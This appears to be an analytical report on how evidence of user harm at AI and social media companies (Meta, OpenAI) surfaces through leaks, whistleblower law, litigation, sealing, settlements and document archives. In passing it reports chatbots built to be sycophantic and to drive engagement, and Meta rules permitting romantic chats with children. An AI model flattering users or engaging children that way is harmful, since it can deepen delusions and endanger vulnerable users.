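The leaked rules for Meta's chatbots show more plainly what the company had approved. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, along with its chief ethicist. Meta said that the examples were erroneous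 and inconsistent with its policies. A mistake is a weak explanation when this many departments approved the document, although reviewers can miss a passage in one that long.

The rules prove that Meta permitted such conversations in writing. They don't show how often its chatbots had them, who had argued for permitting them or whether anyone had objected. Some of this came out five months later in New Mexico's court filing, which included the messages in which Meta's safety staff opposed some romantic companions. The leak got a quicker response, though, as Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report.

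### What OpenAI's staff have described

No one seems to have published a set of internal OpenAI documents on user harm comparable to Haugen's files. The most detailed insider account is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, which is a reason for some caution, but several of the main points come from three or four employees each.

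These employees filled in much of what OpenAI had left out of its own account of the April 2025 update. OpenAI called the update HH internally, and the doubts about it came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members thought HH did too much to keep conversations going, and they created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, a measure of engagement that OpenAI had not mentioned in its account.

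The employees' account also changes which version of ChatGPT matters most in court. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman's public comments suggest that GG was sycophantic too. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the tests of GG and earlier versions would be more relevant to his parents' case than anything about HH.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If so, lawyers who request the company's counts of users in crisis from those months may find that none exist. OpenAI could still produce counts by running its newer software on any conversations it has kept.

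Other employees described much earlier warnings. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Users of Replika, a companion app built on that technology, were becoming dependent on their chatbots. OpenAI staff argued over whether to allow this, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff recognized the general danger years before ChatGPT's launch, but weaker evidence about GPT-4o, a different model released in 2024.

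The most damaging part of the account is what happened after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to reach the goal. To show that, a plaintiff would need records of the product changes that followed and their test results.

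Another insider account, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI did not answer Paul Hebert's notifications about suicide, as he alleges.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

One reason for the shortage of documents may be that OpenAI made it expensive for employees to speak out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox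 then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may not have read every clause before signing, but the documents made his denial much harder to believe.

That summer, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's permission before telling federal authorities anything, and made them give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

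Staff who raise concerns can still lose their jobs. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Without the personnel records and the messages between her managers, outsiders can't tell who is right.

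In the autumn OpenAI fired three more safety employees, whose concerns were about monitoring advanced models rather than harm to ChatGPT users. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked a story to the press and defend their contacts with outside safety groups as part of their work. They say colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is their side of a disputed dismissal, but the remaining staff could be afraid even if the company had good reasons for the firings.

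### Whom the law protects

Suppose the data scientist with the ten slides wants to report her finding that a warmer chatbot set off more self-harm flags. Her legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells. The table compares two laws in force with two bills in Congress.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Ordinary harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Almost entirely left out |
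| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection | Covered if it involves such a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law and "substantial and specific" dangers | Probably covered if serious |
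| FTC Whistleblower Act (bill) | Current and former employees | Violations of consumer protection and antitrust law | Covered if the company acted unfairly or deceptively |

SB 53 would almost certainly not protect her. She works on engagement, and the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Sixty suicides that a chatbot contributed to in 60 separate conversations would not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a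 supervisor. She could rely on it if she reasonably believed that the company was deceiving its customers, but not if she only thought the product was dangerous.

European law gives whistleblowers more protection. If the data scientist worked in Dublin and her employer treated her badly after she made a report, the employer would have to prove that it had another reason. The law would even protect her if she went to the press in some circumstances, for example if she had first told the authorities and they had not acted in time. The European Commission has run an anonymous channel for reporting AI Act violations since November 2025. An employee in San Francisco can use it too, but European law probably won't help her much if an American employer fires her.

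The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close the largest gap in American whistleblower law. It would protect someone who reports what they reasonably believe is a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. LawAI, a legal research group, considers this the bill's most important feature. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with twice her lost pay, and no contract could waive her rights or force her into arbitration. The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers, but not to reporters or outside evaluators such as METR. It also protects only "lawful" acts without specifying whether they include copying confidential files, which could determine whether whistleblowers provide documents or only describe what they remember.

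Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it had not left its committee by mid-2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Picon (2026), in *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language*, reported that the defense bill failed a procedural vote in July, getting 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. The dispute was mainly over the war with Iran. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed version with a Senate committee's version.

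Even supporters of the AI bill want it to go further. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the bill makes silencing agreements unenforceable but, unlike an SEC rule, does not punish companies for imposing them. An employee who doesn't know that her agreement is void may still obey it. Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to protect unpaid outside testers and explicitly forbid companies from taking back equity. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that the bill also offers no rewards.

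The FTC whistleblower bill may be the better fit for ordinary product harm, since the states' suits against Meta and OpenAI rest largely on claims of deception. Three members of Congress introduced the bill on October 9, 2026. The FTC has no comprehensive program to protect or reward people who report violations to it, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

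None of these protections requires an agency to act on a report. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and others opposed any deal that would trade federal whistleblower protection for a ban on state AI laws. They argued that staff would then risk their careers to report conduct that no longer violated any law. The federal bill partly addresses this concern because it would still protect reports of dangers. But a regulator with no law to enforce could do little more than publicize them.

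### Insiders' choices and lawyers' choices

A whistleblower and a plaintiff's lawyer both pick documents that make the company look bad, but the lawyer usually picks from a much larger collection, and both sides can use that collection in court. When Meta answered Haugen, it also chose what to publish, and nobody could make it release the rest.

Choosing which documents to release is most misleading when the documents are studies. Suppose a company runs 20 experiments on harmless features, each with a 5% chance of showing harm by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If an employee leaks only that experiment, the document is genuine but supports a false conclusion. A lawyer could also present only that experiment, but the company could then produce the other 19. Selection is much less misleading when the question is what executives knew. If Zuckerberg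 received Béjar's email, a hundred reassuring emails would not change that, though they might make it more reasonable for him to have done nothing.

Employees may know, as the virtual reality researchers did, that a study was cancelled or a note deleted, even when lawyers could not discover this by searching the surviving files.

The risk of retaliation makes a whistleblower somewhat more believable, because few people would give up $2 million for a claim they thought was false. But a sincere whistleblower can still misunderstand another team's decision, and one who was fired may also be acting on a grievance. The same risk makes a lack of whistleblowers poor evidence that a company has no serious problems, since its staff may be staying quiet to protect their equity.

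Insiders are often most useful to lawyers who later seek evidence, because they reveal which records to request. Plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases can now ask by name for the results of the HH test, the Model Behavior team's Slack channel and the "Code Orange" memo.

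## Which evidence never reaches the public

Lawyers in the ChatGPT cases could obtain the results of the HH test without anyone outside the litigation reading them. For an internal document to become public through a lawsuit, someone must have suffered a harm that a court will hear a case about. A lawyer must then get the document into the public court file over the company's objections, usually before the two sides settle.

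### Harms that no court examines

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examines US federal court opinions in disputes over AI. In April 2026, Yu and Hutson searched an official database and found 727 opinions with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They discarded 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559, the oldest from 2006. They developed their categories by reading some of the opinions and had an AI model sort the rest.

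In 217 of the 559, AI was only a tool used in the court case, for example when a litigant filed papers that a chatbot had written. The table shows what the other 342 were about.

| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 11% |
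| Discrimination and fairness | 22 | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 5% |

One company's complaint that another had used its AI service without paying counted as harmful conduct, as an injury suit over a chatbot would. Fewer than 38 opinions were therefore about people whom AI had physically or mentally hurt.

Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures and harms. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of the incidents. More than a quarter were safety problems, failures or limitations of AI systems, and another 8.5% involved disinformation, surveillance or influence on a large scale. Neither of these last two groups had a clear counterpart among the opinions. Copyright and patent disputes, the largest group in court, hardly appeared in the database. Yu and Hutson conclude that federal outcomes depend less on where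 AI causes harm than on which harms existing law recognizes.

That conclusion is probably right, but the percentages don't measure how many harms go unlitigated. The database depends on what people notice and report. The opinions come only from federal courts, so they leave out state cases such as the Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts against Meta and the coordinated ChatGPT suits. The search also missed opinions that mention only an "algorithm". The absence of whole categories is more convincing than the difference between any two percentages.

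Several legal rules keep harms out of court. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury of her own. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug to a hundred people and all of them ignored it, the developer's logs would contain evidence of a serious fault, but probably none of them could sue for negligence. Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of public records. In many discrimination cases, the plaintiff has to prove intent, which is very hard when an opaque program made the decision.

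Section 230 can end a case before a court considers whether the product caused harm. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. The appeals court held that the statute barred their claims, so it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks. Companies usually raise such defences early, and if they win, they may not have to hand over any documents.

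Yu and Hutson describe these obstacles but don't count how many cases each one ended, so their study can't show which matters most. They also point to class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together, as one way around the cost of suing. Class actions accounted for 37 of the 150 opinions with individual plaintiffs. But they work best when everyone was harmed in the same way, as with an illegal automated call, and would work much less well for chatbot users whose conversations were all different.

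One successful lawsuit can open the records of a product that millions of people use, even if most of the people it injured never sue. The bigger gap in the public evidence comes from the kinds of harm that produce no lawsuits at all.

### Documents under seal

By October 2025 the social media cases had produced millions of pages of internal documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025). The public has probably seen only a small part of them.

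The states had to black out many paragraphs of their 233-page complaint against Meta because the company had marked the information confidential, according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023). About a month later, Meta agreed to release nearly all of it. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General said that only details identifying some non-executive employees stayed hidden. In one newly visible passage, the states alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had vetoed a ban on image filters that imitate plastic surgery, although the 21 independent experts Meta had consulted warned of severe effects on adolescents and people with eating disorders.

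That allegation does not appear to contain a trade secret. But a company's lawyers have good reason to mark too much as confidential, because marking a document takes almost no effort and failing to mark one could be expensive.

The exhibits took longer to become public. At the October 2025 hearing in Los Angeles, the companies' lawyers objected repeatedly when Judge Kuhl let the plaintiffs show documents before she had fully ruled on sealing, Bloomberg Government reported. In January 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, published an index of Meta exhibits from the federal litigation that were still only "partially unsealed". More documents followed in October, when Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported an internal goal to get academics to "disavow" and "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to declining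 mental health. By then two juries had ruled against Meta and the states had settled. The goal would have interested anyone weighing the academic debate, though it doesn't show that Haidt is right about social media.

Judges often seal evidence in cases about dangerous products. In 2019 Reuters journalists reviewed 115 of the largest groups of federal product liability cases from the previous two decades. They found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them, usually without giving a reason.

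### What settlements leave untested

When a case settles, the protective order usually stays in force, and it often requires the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy what they received. Only the documents they filed with the court can become public, and the company's witnesses never have to explain those to a jury.

Character.AI's settlements with families ended their cases before trial, and Meta's settlement with the states stopped a trial partway through. In July 2025, Meta's shareholders went to trial in Delaware over privacy failures that they said had cost the company more than $8 billion. *Meta Seeks Exhibit Protections As Del. Privacy Trial Looms* (Montgomery, 2025) reports that shortly before the trial, a lawyer for Meta asked the court to limit the public display of exhibits. The defendants settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg had testified.

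Semafor's *US court to hear landmark tech addiction case* (2026) warned that courts are rarely a good place to settle scientific questions. The warning is true of verdicts, but cross-examination can establish what a document means.

Judges seldom seal settlements. In a 2004 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Reagan and colleagues found sealed settlement agreements in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases. But most settlements are never filed in court, so that count would not include private confidentiality agreements.

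A family may have good reasons to agree to secrecy in a settlement. It gets the money sooner, avoids the risk of losing and keeps its child's history out of the newspapers. The company may also pay extra for secrecy. The product's other users lose out, and they have no say in the agreement.

An opioid lawsuit shows how serious this loss can be. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, in 2001. The judge sealed evidence about how Purdue had marketed the drug, and in 2004 the state settled for $10 million. Doctors went on prescribing OxyContin for years without access to that evidence, and nobody can know how many deaths its release would have prevented.

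### How the tobacco files became public

The tobacco companies' files, by contrast, became public. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), began working with its library to put about 10,000 pages of leaked Brown & Williamson documents online. He recalls in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public* that he had no idea how far the project would grow.

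Four years later, the major tobacco companies settled with 46 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Technical Recommendations for Preserving Industry Documents Disclosed in Litigation* (2021) reports that the settlement released 40 million pages. A foundation created by the settlement gave UCSF $15 million, half of it for a permanent library that opened in 2002. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had committed fraud and ordered them to keep publishing documents on smoking and health from their lawsuits until 2021.

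By July 2024 the tobacco collection contained 17.2 million documents, or 101 million pages (Glantz, 2024, *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million*). Including its collections from other industries, the library had more than 26 million documents by the end of 2025 (Tasker, *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*).

Researchers had used the tobacco files in more than 1,000 papers and reports by 2021. The most famous findings concern what the companies knew. In 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Three decades later, the heads of the big tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Decades of investigations and lawsuits revealed that addiction was central to the cigarette business, according to *Up in Smoke*, a law review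 article that compares tobacco with social media.

The files also contained evidence of harm that the companies had never published. In the 1980s, Philip Morris tested secondhand smoke on rats at a laboratory in Germany. Suzaynn Schick and Glantz found the results in the archive and published an analysis in *Tobacco Control* in 2005. Gram for gram, fresh smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was about four times as toxic as the smoke the smoker inhales. Outside scientists had already shown, mostly through observational research, that secondhand smoke was dangerous. The company's experiments added a direct comparison under controlled conditions, though in animals.

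Later settlements copied the idea. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run an archive of opioid lawsuit documents, which grew from 3.3 million in July 2024 to more than 6 million by the end of 2025. The collection from one drug maker, Endo, will eventually contain about 4 million. Another collection holds 4.9 million documents that the e-cigarette company Juul had to release under settlements with North Carolina and a group of other states. According to Glantz, reporters used the Juul files to reveal the company's connection to a cardiologist who had consistently defended e-cigarettes as an independent expert.

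### What the Vioxx files corrected

The case of the painkiller Vioxx is a better test of whether internal documents can change the scientific record as well as a company's reputation. Its maker, Merck, compared it with an older drug, naproxen, in a trial of 8,076 people with arthritis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, reporting 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. The article left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Including them raises the ratio from about four to one to five to one. The article had also suggested that the extra heart attacks occurred only among patients at high risk of heart disease, but the three omitted patients were all at low risk.

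Merck said in its defence that the three heart attacks happened after a cutoff date fixed in advance. But that date was a month earlier than the cutoff for stomach problems, on which Vioxx did better. Merck had also reported the heart attacks to the US drug regulator, which made them public in early 2001. A memo from the litigation later showed that some of the authors had known about them months before the article came out, and in December 2005 the journal published an expression of concern. Regulators learned little new about the drug's danger from the memo, but it showed how the article had come to understate that danger.

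Merck also tested whether Vioxx could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease, and the published articles described the drug as well tolerated. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal studied the litigation documents and reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2008 that Merck's own analysis, from April 2001, had counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. The figures Merck gave the regulator that July left out most deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking the drug. They showed a much smaller gap, with 29 deaths in the Vioxx group and 17 in the placebo group.

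Merck argued that such late deaths had nothing to do with Vioxx. But the standard method is to count everyone, because patients may stop taking a drug when it makes them ill. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial showed the risk to the heart, so the public did not need the lawsuits to learn that it was dangerous. But the documents proved more than the published articles, because Merck had finished large randomized trials and its files contained the results. No comparable trial results have emerged from the social media cases, where Meta stopped Project Mercury after the pilot.

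### How researchers read millions of documents

No one can read 100 million pages, so a researcher has to start by searching. The obvious words often fail because companies have their own vocabulary. Someone studying secondhand smoke, for example, would do better to search for "sidestream", the industry's word for smoke from the burning end of a cigarette. The researcher then searches for the authors, project name and laboratory listed in the first useful report. She can also read the documents with neighboring control numbers, which often came from the same folder. She stops when new searches turn up only documents she has already seen.

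This depends heavily on good labels. The UCSF Industry Documents Library recommends that companies supply dozens of details about each document, such as whose files it came from, who received it, what was attached and which discovery request it answered. Labels also help with counting. An email to twenty people may appear twenty times, so the library has an option to hide probable duplicates.

A search finds examples, but a researcher needs a random sample to estimate how typical they are. Suppose she finds 30 emails in which staff warn that a chatbot's memory feature is harming users. The archive has 6,000 emails about the feature, so she reads 300 of them at random and finds nine warnings. That is 3%, or about 180 among the 6,000, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 340. Staff wrote many more warnings than the 30 she first found, but warnings were still a small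 share of the emails about the feature.

Researchers then compare the documents with records that the company did not create. In the opioid archive, Washington Post reporters found a list of 239 medical professionals whom the drug maker Mallinckrodt had ranked as its top prescribers in 2013. The reporters learned that more than a quarter of them had later been convicted of crimes related to their practice, lost their licences or had them suspended, or paid fines over alleged wrongdoing. The list alone showed only whom the company valued as customers, but together with the court and licensing records it was evidence about the kind of prescribing that the company's sales depended on.

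### Biases that an archive keeps

An archive built from lawsuits contains what lawyers asked for. In the social media cases, investigators are using Frances Haugen's leak to choose whose files to search and which search terms to use, according to Kazakian and Martinian (2026), in *Investigators mine a Meta whistleblower's 2021 disclosures to build discovery roadmaps*. A future archive might therefore have many documents on the subjects covered by her leak and few on those she never saw. Researchers can't assume that the company ignored a subject because the archive has little on it. If the archive records the discovery request behind each document, they can at least see what the lawyers were looking for.

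Some files are also missing because the company withheld them as privileged or someone deleted them, and some decisions were never written down because staff made them by phone. A random sample doesn't fix this, since it draws only on the available files. The UCSF library wants companies to list every withheld document with its date, author and subject, so that researchers can at least see what was withheld. Researchers can also look for replies to a missing email or interview people who were there.

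Readers also remember vivid quotations, such as a Meta researcher calling her team "basically pushers", and forget dull memos. Careful researchers check whether the writer had any authority, who replied and whether the company then acted. The 1963 tobacco memo deserves its fame because the general counsel wrote it and the company's own nicotine research supported his claims.

Good papers on industry documents also report their search terms and dates so others can repeat the work. This matters because many of the researchers, including Glantz, openly campaign against the industries they study. An open archive lets a company's defenders look for documents that its critics overlooked.

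### What companies may reasonably keep secret

The case for openness is strongest when the harm is likely to happen again. A test showing that flattering chatbots worsen delusions would matter to every company that trains a chatbot, to doctors, and to families who could face the same harm, whereas a report on one defective batch of heaters mostly matters to the people who bought them.

Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold some material, but most secrets lose value over time. The UCSF library recommends letting companies withhold a trade secret for three years after the date of the document, and longer only if an independent reviewer agrees to each extension. The 2006 judgment against the tobacco companies also required a review every three years. This approach would suit AI companies because a competitor would gain little from the launch review of a retired model, though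 it might still learn something from the training methods.

User privacy is a much better reason for secrecy, and it doesn't weaken with time. A woman who told a chatbot about her abortion or her debts did not agree to have the conversation put in a public archive. No court should publish conversation logs in bulk, even with the names removed.

Some details could also help people misuse a model, such as the exact wording that defeats its safeguards or the threshold at which software flags a conversation. A company can usually black out those lines and still release the rest of the report, including the date staff found the weakness, how often attempts to exploit it worked and how long the company took to fix it. Model weights don't need to be in a public archive.

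Openness can also discourage companies from doing candid research, because managers will prefer not to commission reports that may end up online. The alleged screening of Meta's virtual reality studies after Haugen's leak suggests this effect. Secrecy has a similar drawback, since a company that can hide a bad result has less reason to act on it. A disclosure rule that applied to all companies would at least prevent the company that does the most research from being the only one embarrassed.

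### Ways to let more out

The main remedies reach different documents, so they work better together than alone.

| Remedy | What the public gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sealing | Documents that lawyers have filed in court | Most documents never get that far |
| Redaction | Most of a document, without the names and secrets | The company usually decides what to black out |
| Posting trial exhibits online | The documents that the jury saw | Few cases reach trial |
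| Release clauses in settlements | Potentially everything the company handed over | The company has to agree |
| Archives with vetted access | Findings from material too private to publish | Few people can check the findings |

Since 1990, Florida law has barred courts from entering orders that conceal a public hazard and has made private agreements that do so void. But the law defines a hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again, and a chatbot company would dispute that its product fits that definition.

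In the US government's antitrust case against Google, the judge allowed either side to post admitted exhibits online once lawyers had used them in open court, and later let a press representative request copies. Judges in trials over chatbots could make similar orders.

Redaction works much better when someone independent reviews it. The UCSF library proposes that the company publish a log explaining each redaction, that any member of the public be able to challenge one, and that an independent official, paid by the company, decide disputes.

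Release clauses have produced by far the most documents. Attorneys general are in the best position to demand them, because they represent the public and don't need the money the way an injured family does. The main reported terms of Meta's settlement with the states were money, product changes and an auditor. EPIC, a privacy group, noted that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts are continuing, so a later settlement could still include a release clause.

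No court, government or university seems to have created a public archive of the exhibits from the social media trials. The closest substitute is a website of emails, presentations and expert testimony from the state and federal cases, which the Tech Oversight Project launched in February 2026 as the first Los Angeles trial began. The group said in its announcement that children's addiction was core to the companies' business model, so the site is unlikely to feature documents that helped the defence. Campaigners also compiled the catalogue of Meta studies that After Babel promotes. Harvard's FBarchive, which *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* drew on, is a scholarly collection, but it holds Haugen's leaked files rather than trial exhibits. Anyone who wants the federal exhibits in context has to look through the court's online records and pay by the page.

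A website that depends on one organization's interest may not last. The news site The Intercept built an archive for the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, but its parent company closed the archive in 2019, citing other editorial priorities. A permanent archive is cheap compared with the lawsuits. The UCSF Industry Documents Library estimated in 2021 that processing 10 million pages and keeping them online indefinitely would cost about $3 million if the company delivered them in good order, and $5.3 million if the library had to redact and label them itself. The larger sum is about 0.03% of what Meta agreed to pay the states.

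Conversation logs would need a separate archive where approved researchers could analyze the chats on secure computers and publish only totals and carefully disguised examples. The company should not run this archive. In 1999 British American Tobacco opened a depository for its documents in Guildford, England, and, according to Glantz, spied on the researchers who came to read them.

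## What records AI labs should keep

Lawsuits give companies a reason to write down and keep less, which limits what an archive can hold. A company that studies whether its product hurts people may be producing evidence against itself. Vanian (2026) made this point in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, after the two verdicts against Meta in March 2026. Meta had hired social scientists partly to show that it took its effects on users seriously, and their work then became a liability in court.

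Suppose, for a rough calculation, that there is a one-in-five chance that a chatbot's memory feature harms users. If it does and the company never checks, lawsuits will cost the company $100 million. A study would cost $2 million. If the study found harm, removing the feature would cost $30 million in lost business, and the users already hurt would cite the study and win $80 million. On average, not checking costs the company 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, while checking costs $2 million + 0.2 × ($30 million + $80 million), or $24 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the study, even though it could protect every later user.

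Companies also care about their users and reputations, so the choice is rarely this simple. But staff on Meta's Project Mercury discussed how its results would look if they leaked.

### How Meta's research changed after 2021

The best evidence that companies respond to leaks by avoiding knowledge of harm is testimony about Meta after Frances Haugen's leak. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Meta assigned a lawyer to each researcher on a sensitive subject, and that the lawyer had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage. He alleged that Meta ruled out topics and survey questions, softened or erased findings, and had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

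In one of Sattizahn's early surveys of users of Meta's virtual reality headsets, 44% reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Among women, 47% said such harm had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men. He says Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to have.

Cayce Savage was the only researcher assigned to young people's use of Meta's headsets. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage describes working on a plan to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10. The plan needed research with children aged 10 to 12, but Meta's lawyers spent months looking for a way to allow it and never gave permission. Savage read public app reviews instead to learn what was happening to children. Senators who saw the group's documents wrote that a "Social Issues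 Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Blackburn).

Meta says that research leaders choose the studies and that its lawyers only advise and never edit results. It says the changes after the leak were meant to make research more accurate. Savage replies that lawyers rejected studies and edited reports, and that Meta's count of almost 180 approved studies includes some that never took place. One example is Project Horton, a study of how to check users' ages. Meta says it dropped the project because it was already developing parental controls and a birth date check. Savage says that Meta had released the parental controls before it approved the project.

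Meta kept studying teenagers well after the leak. Two of its largest known surveys, with 4,000 and 60,000 people, date from 2023. If the researchers are right, Meta mainly changed which questions its staff could ask and how they could describe the answers. Outsiders would find that harder to notice than a drop in the number of studies.

Nobody seems to have published similar evidence about AI labs, and OpenAI took part with MIT in the trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness. But *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports researchers' concern that AI companies concentrate on how their models behave and neglect how the models affect people, especially children. Kate Blocker, quoted in TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, sees "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect children's development. Fear of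 lawsuits could explain the gap, but chatbots are also new and such studies take time.

### Lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers

Internal messages support part of the whistleblowers' account, though they concern Facebook and Instagram. After the District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, Meta handed over four documents during discovery, then demanded them back, claiming privilege. In these documents, researchers told each other what Meta's lawyers had advised between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced the federal litigation over teenagers' mental health.

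In an October 23, 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, D.C. Superior Court Judge Yvonne Williams describes advice that Meta's lawyers gave its researchers. The lawyers told them to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The lawyers also tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect legal advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct, and ruled that Meta could not withhold the four disputed documents.

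Williams found only probable cause, and wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta answered that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reported that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it recharacterized the messages.

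Two judges in California considered the same documents and disagreed with her. Judge Kuhl held that lawyers may confidentially advise a company on what to research next, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Kuhl's ruling appears in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed in support of Meta. In the federal litigation, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang also left the lawyers' advice privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

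Kang's reasoning is the most useful for record-keeping. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that Kang would not have protected advice to destroy evidence. But Meta still had the earlier versions of the study proposal and the slides, so anyone could compare them with the later ones. Kang ordered Meta to hand over the versions it had not yet produced and warned that his ruling would lose its basis if they did not exist.

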